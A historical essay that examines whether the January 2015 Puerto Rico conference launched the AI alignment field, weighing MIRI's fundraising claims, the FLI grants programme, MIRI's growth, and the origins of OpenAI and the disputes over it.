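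Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets had put off some strong applicants at leading institutions, and that this might partly explain why deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks, although deep learning was already behind much of the recent progress that the open letter had celebrated.

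After eighteen months, Open Philanthropy reported that the programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. About eight projects would probably not have been funded without its money, and six of those had gone fairly well. It had become more worried that some researchers were relabelling their existing work as safety research, which FLI's rules forbade. Lempel thought taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time. These verdicts are not wholly independent, because FLI's staff reviewed both accounts before publication, and Daniel Dewey, who supplied many of the later judgements, had helped FLI run the competition.

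Open Philanthropy thought that eight of the grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with doing the most good, who would have been "somewhat likely" to pursue similar projects anyway. It didn't name them, but MIRI was probably one, since it had many supporters in that community and had compiled its technical agenda before Musk donated anything. MIRI's grants mainly paid for more of the research it already intended to do.

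## MIRI's claim that January 2015 was the turning point

MIRI received only a small part of the grant money, but its claim for the conference concerned the whole field. In *An Astounding Year*, which MIRI published for donors in July 2015, Soares wrote that "as far as I can tell, the turning point occurred in January 2015". His argument runs as follows:

1. In mid-2014, fewer than five people worked full-time on alignment, and mainstream discussions of AI's effects on society ignored smarter-than-human systems.
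2. Soares landed in San Juan expecting objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead he met a "rapidly-formed consensus" that many challenges lay ahead, and a shared wish to work on them.
3. The consensus produced the open letter, and the speed with which AI researchers were changing direction impressed Musk, who gave $10 million.
4. Institutions followed. The main AI conferences scheduled sessions on safety, Bostrom got money for a new research centre, and CSER in Cambridge began hiring.

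Soares expected that some people would one day see the conference as "the birthplace of the field of AI alignment". He also thought this was a critical moment to donate to MIRI, whose summer fundraiser opened the next day.

### The field in 2014

Soares's figure of "fewer than five" depends on counting only full-time technical researchers, but it is defensible on that basis. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares were all at MIRI by mid-2014, which leaves room for one more person in the rest of the world. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was about as large as MIRI, and each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). But most of the Oxford staff worked on strategy rather than on technical problems.

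Soares defined the field more broadly for the period after the conference than for the period before it. In June 2015, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether anyone outside MIRI was working directly on "friendly AI". Soares replied that it depended on the meaning of the term. He said the FLI grants would soon pay for lots of people if it included work such as making machine-learning systems easier to understand, but he knew of nobody outside MIRI working on a theory of highly reliable advanced agents. In July he counted the handful of specialists before the conference and pointed to the whole grants programme after it, so some of the growth he described came from the change of definition.

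His claim was better supported for public discussion in mid-2014, when Bostrom's book had only just come out. But a lot changed in the six months between the book and the conference. In MIRI's review of 2014, Muehlhauser wrote that outreach by Bostrom and others that year was largely why the website Edge.org devoted its widely read annual question for 2015 to long-term AI risk. *An Astounding Year* itself supports dating the change to before the conference. The first sign of change Soares mentions is that Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, then the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, were all citing Bostrom's book.

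Other people saw a trend already under way. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a LessWrong post written soon after the conference, predicted "another extraordinary year" for AI risk going mainstream, which implies that 2014 had been one too. Soares himself had described a longer process in June, when he said the "huge wave of interest" began with Bostrom's book and gave FLI and its conference a large share of the credit. MIRI's review of 2015 also names both the book and the conference as causes. If the conference was a turning point, it was one for AI researchers rather than the public.

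### How much the researchers agreed

FLI kept journalists out, so the only first-hand accounts of the mood in San Juan come from participants. FLI's account agrees with Soares's. In *2015*, FLI's review of the year, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that "essentially everyone" there had signed the open letter by the end. Both accounts come from organisations that wanted the conference to succeed. The guests had also accepted an invitation from an institute founded to reduce risks to human survival, so they were probably more sympathetic to its concerns than AI researchers in general.

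Even if Soares described the mood accurately, the consensus he found does not answer the objections he expected. He had expected people to dispute that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. They agreed that "many challenges lie ahead", but a researcher who worried about unemployment and self-driving cars could agree with that and still think superintelligence was a fantasy.

Soares's answers in June suggest that the deeper disagreement had survived. Someone asked how MIRI would deal with AI researchers who rejected key parts of its case, and he described several groups of them:

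- Some thought that whatever an AI did would be fine, because it would be humanity's progeny.
- Others thought a truly intelligent machine could not pursue a stupid goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.
- Others accepted that good behaviour would not come by default, but thought advanced AI was hundreds of years away.
- Others thought the problem was pressing, but that better theory was not what was missing.

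Soares also mentioned a recent dinner with AI scientists, some of them very sceptical about the long-term safety problem. Yet everyone there, even the sceptics, expected AI to improve very fast once it reached roughly human level, which is one of the main reasons people at MIRI were worried. Soares admitted that he did not know what to make of this. His answers, written only five weeks before his July post, give a more believable picture of the field than the post does.

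### Musk's money and the new institutions

Musk's reason for giving the money is uncertain. Soares says the researchers' change of direction impressed Musk, but this is MIRI's interpretation, and Soares does not quote him. The timing fits this explanation. According to Conn, Musk announced the donation at the end of the conference, just after spending time with the guests and before thousands of strangers signed the letter.

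But Musk was already worried about AI when he arrived. He had warned about it publicly in 2014, and *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay critical of his later decisions, traces his concern to arguments that people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom were making. The conference may help explain why he gave the money in January and why he gave it to FLI, but not why he thought AI was dangerous.

The institutions on Soares's list have very different connections to the San Juan conference. Bostrom's centre has the clearest connection, since it got $1.5 million from the grants programme. The workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI's annual conference has the weakest. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, organised the workshop, where MIRI presented its 2014 paper on corrigibility. It took place in the same month as the San Juan conference, so Walsh must have planned it and invited papers well before that conference.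 In the fundraising appeal, however, Soares (2015) listed the announcement of this workshop among the things that had happened "in the ensuing weeks and months".

Three people from FLI helped to organise a symposium on the social effects of machine learning, with a panel on long-term research, at NIPS, the big machine-learning conference, in December. At IJCAI, an international AI conference held that July, Walsh and Russell presented an open letter against autonomous weapons. The letter also came out of the new alliance between FLI and AI researchers, but it had little to do with superintelligence.

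CSER had helped to pay for the conference, so it was partly a cause of it. The publicity may have contributed to CSER's own expansion, but Soares did not say who gave CSER the "large grants" that paid for new staff. In December, Cambridge and three other universities launched a separate centre on the future of intelligence with $15 million over ten years, which CSER had helped to secure.

Without the conference, Bostrom's book would still have been a best-seller, and Musk would still have been worried about AI and rich enough to fund research on it. Walsh's workshop would have gone ahead, and GiveWell's staff had already been discussing AI risk informally for several years. But for a while at least, there would probably have been no public statement signed by the heads of DeepMind, the president of AAAI and the most famous neural-network researchers, which made it much easier for other academics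 to take an interest without embarrassment. There would probably also have been no grants competition open to those academics. Conn also credits the conference with inspiring a group of economists and business leaders to write their own open letter about AI's effect on the economy. Calling the conference the field's "birthplace" is too strong, but it probably saved the field a year or two and gave FLI a central place in it.

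Soares partly conceded this in the same post. He thanked MIRI's long-standing donors and wrote that much of the momentum could plausibly be traced to "exchanges at early summits or on blogs" and to early research. This is hard to reconcile with a birth in January 2015, but it makes sense in a letter to donors, who wanted to hear that the world had changed and that their earlier gifts had helped change it.

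### MIRI's growth and the appeal for money

MIRI doubled its core research team in 2015, from three people to six. LaVictoire joined first, followed by Taylor in August, Critch in September and Garrabrant in December, while Soares left research to run the organisation. Muehlhauser counted four full-time researchers in March, after LaVictoire had joined and before Soares left research.

The team had grown faster in proportion before the conference. According to MIRI, it grew from one full-time technical researcher to three during 2014. The net gain was two people that year and three in 2015, which is weak evidence of a turning point. One recruit, Garrabrant, had also been a visiting researcher at MIRI in 2014, although MIRI says the six summer workshops and three-week fellowship it ran in 2015 led to his job offer.

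MIRI's new connections are better evidence for the conference's influence. Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, who were both prominent in San Juan, became MIRI research advisors in the summer. MIRI also wrote that it had been building relationships with DeepMind and other companies "in the wake of" the conference. Soares told the forum in June that he had many opportunities that Muehlhauser had lacked a year earlier.

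Soares's case for giving to MIRI in 2015 relied on the opportunity being temporary. In the appeal, he warned that the momentum might fade within a few years, or that people might spend it entirely on short-term projects such as making drones and driverless cars safer. MIRI already had a research agenda, while other groups were only beginning to think about the problem, so it had a chance to influence what the new field worked on. Soares therefore expected a donation in 2015 to do much more good than one several years later.

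One of the questioners in June objected that if Musk was now paying for this research, a small donation to MIRI mattered less than before. Soares answered that people often overestimated how many donors MIRI had. Ten people giving as much as its most generous individual supporters, he said, would together match what Peter Thiel's foundation gave MIRI each year. He added that it would be some time before MIRI could cover its costs with large grants.

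That is a good answer about MIRI's budget, but it doesn't show that the moment was critical. In June, Soares had said that MIRI was short of talent rather than money, though he expected money to become the constraint again by the end of the year. He had also been franker about the new interest in AI, saying that his expectations for the next five years ranged from "well that was a nice fad while it lasted" to billions of dollars flowing into the field.

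In a 2023 podcast interview, MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, said that MIRI had mostly pursued lines of research "that haven't really panned out". He thought this was respectable, since nobody could have known in advance, and that is fair. But the 2015 donors were paying for a chance to shape the field, and by his account most of the research they funded did not achieve what MIRI had hoped.

### OpenAI

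On 11 December 2015, Musk and Altman launched OpenAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory with $1 billion in promised funding. MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), published the same day, called this the biggest news of the month. Soares, who had been talking to Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, wrote that he was "excited", and "optimistic" that OpenAI would produce promising alignment research as well as research on making AI more capable.

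In November 2021 Soares crossed out this sentence and added a correction. As far as he could remember, he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism", but had expressed only the optimism. He had thought of OpenAI mainly as an organisation that would make AI more capable, and had hoped it would do a good amount of alignment research too. The correction is also a reason to read *An Astounding Year* with some caution. It shows that he held back doubts at least once that year when writing publicly about people MIRI hoped to work with, though it doesn't prove that he held back similar doubts in July.

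Yudkowsky's later judgement is far harsher. In the 2023 interview he recalled a conference about the risk of an AI disaster that Musk had attended. He had hoped that powerful people would now notice the danger and humanity would begin to act as if it cared. He said the conference led instead to OpenAI, which was "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". According to Big Think, he told the journalist Ezra Klein in October 2025 that he realised on the day OpenAI launched that humanity would probably not survive.

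Yudkowsky very probably meant the Puerto Rico conference, though he did not name it. He dated his disappointment to 2015, and he and Musk were both in San Juan that January. Musk also joined a panel with Bostrom, Russell and Soares at an effective altruism conference at Google that summer, but that event was not mainly about AI.

Yudkowsky's complaint offers some support for Soares's account of the mood. *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion of a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky, addressed his claim that OpenAI's launch had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation". If that spirit existed, Soares had not simply invented it for donors. As Soares's colleague at MIRI, Yudkowsky was not a neutral witness, but he was not trying to raise money with this story.

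Whether OpenAI "came out of" the conference is much less clear. The best evidence is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and by OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, Altman, who had not been in San Juan, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation."

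This exchange suggests that Musk did not leave San Juan with a plan for a laboratory. Altman proposed it more than four months later. None of the 2015 emails in the collection mentions the conference, but they do mention Google and DeepMind, which Google owned. In November, Musk wanted to announce much more than $100 million so that the project would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Two months later he wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

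Fortune (2026) reported that Musk gave a more personal explanation in court in April 2026, tracing the whole story of OpenAI to an insult from Larry Page, a Google co-founder. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported evidence that Musk and Altman had agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook.

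Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its original mission, so he had a reason to tell a story about noble origins. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported that he lost the case. His emails are more reliable because he wrote them at the time, although lawyers and OpenAI's publicists chose which ones to release for their own reasons. The emails agree with his testimony on the main point, that he did not trust Google with AI. Nothing in them supports Yudkowsky's explanation that Musk chose openness because his friends were calling him a Luddite.

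The conference may still have helped in a smaller way. The Future of Life Institute (2015) lists Ilya Sutskever, who became one of OpenAI's leading scientists, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in the San Juan group photograph. Some months before OpenAI's launch, both men joined Musk at a dinner where Altman discussed starting an AI organisation. They could easily have met without San Juan, since the field was small. And if Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments first alarmed Musk, MIRI's earlier writing did more to bring about OpenAI than the conference did.

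### Whether OpenAI made things worse

Yudkowsky objected above all to OpenAI's promise of openness. In a launch interview reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few, and Altman wanted AI to be "freely available to everyone". Yudkowsky thought it hardly mattered who owned a very powerful system when nobody knew how to make one safe. He thought even a safe one would probably depend on deliberate limits, which anyone with a copy could remove.

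The blogger Scott Alexander had made a similar argument within a week of the launch, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). In his scenario, anyone can build an atomic bomb at home, but a bomb built slightly wrong will blow up half the planet. The elites send instructions to every household to stop any one country from monopolising the weapon, and within a week everyone is dead. FLI reprinted the essay on its website, although Musk was its largest donor.

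OpenAI's founders were less committed to openness than they sounded. In January 2016 someone sent Musk this essay, and he forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything helped recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered, "Yup." Altman had also proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. This weakens the charge that they meant to hand dangerous systems to everyone, but makes their public statements look rather misleading.

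Participants in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* disagreed about the more serious charge, that OpenAI had started a race. OpenAI's critics argued that there were now two leading laboratories instead of one, which made it harder for everyone to slow down together. They also argued that OpenAI had shown other companies what to build by publishing its work on large language models. Others replied that the race would have happened anyway. One suggested that OpenAI's smaller budget had even helped, because if DeepMind had been first to show what such models could do, it could have scaled them up faster, leaving less time to prepare.

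OpenAI's defenders also pointed to its safety research. Altman had told Musk in June 2015 that safety "should be a first-class requirement", and OpenAI employed Christiano on its alignment team for years. One participant who knew some of its staff said they were willing to do safety research relevant to human survival. A critic answered that most of its best safety researchers had left by 2021 and could probably have done the same work at DeepMind. The claim about DeepMind is hard to settle, but it would be stronger if DeepMind had been certain to hire them and give them as much freedom.
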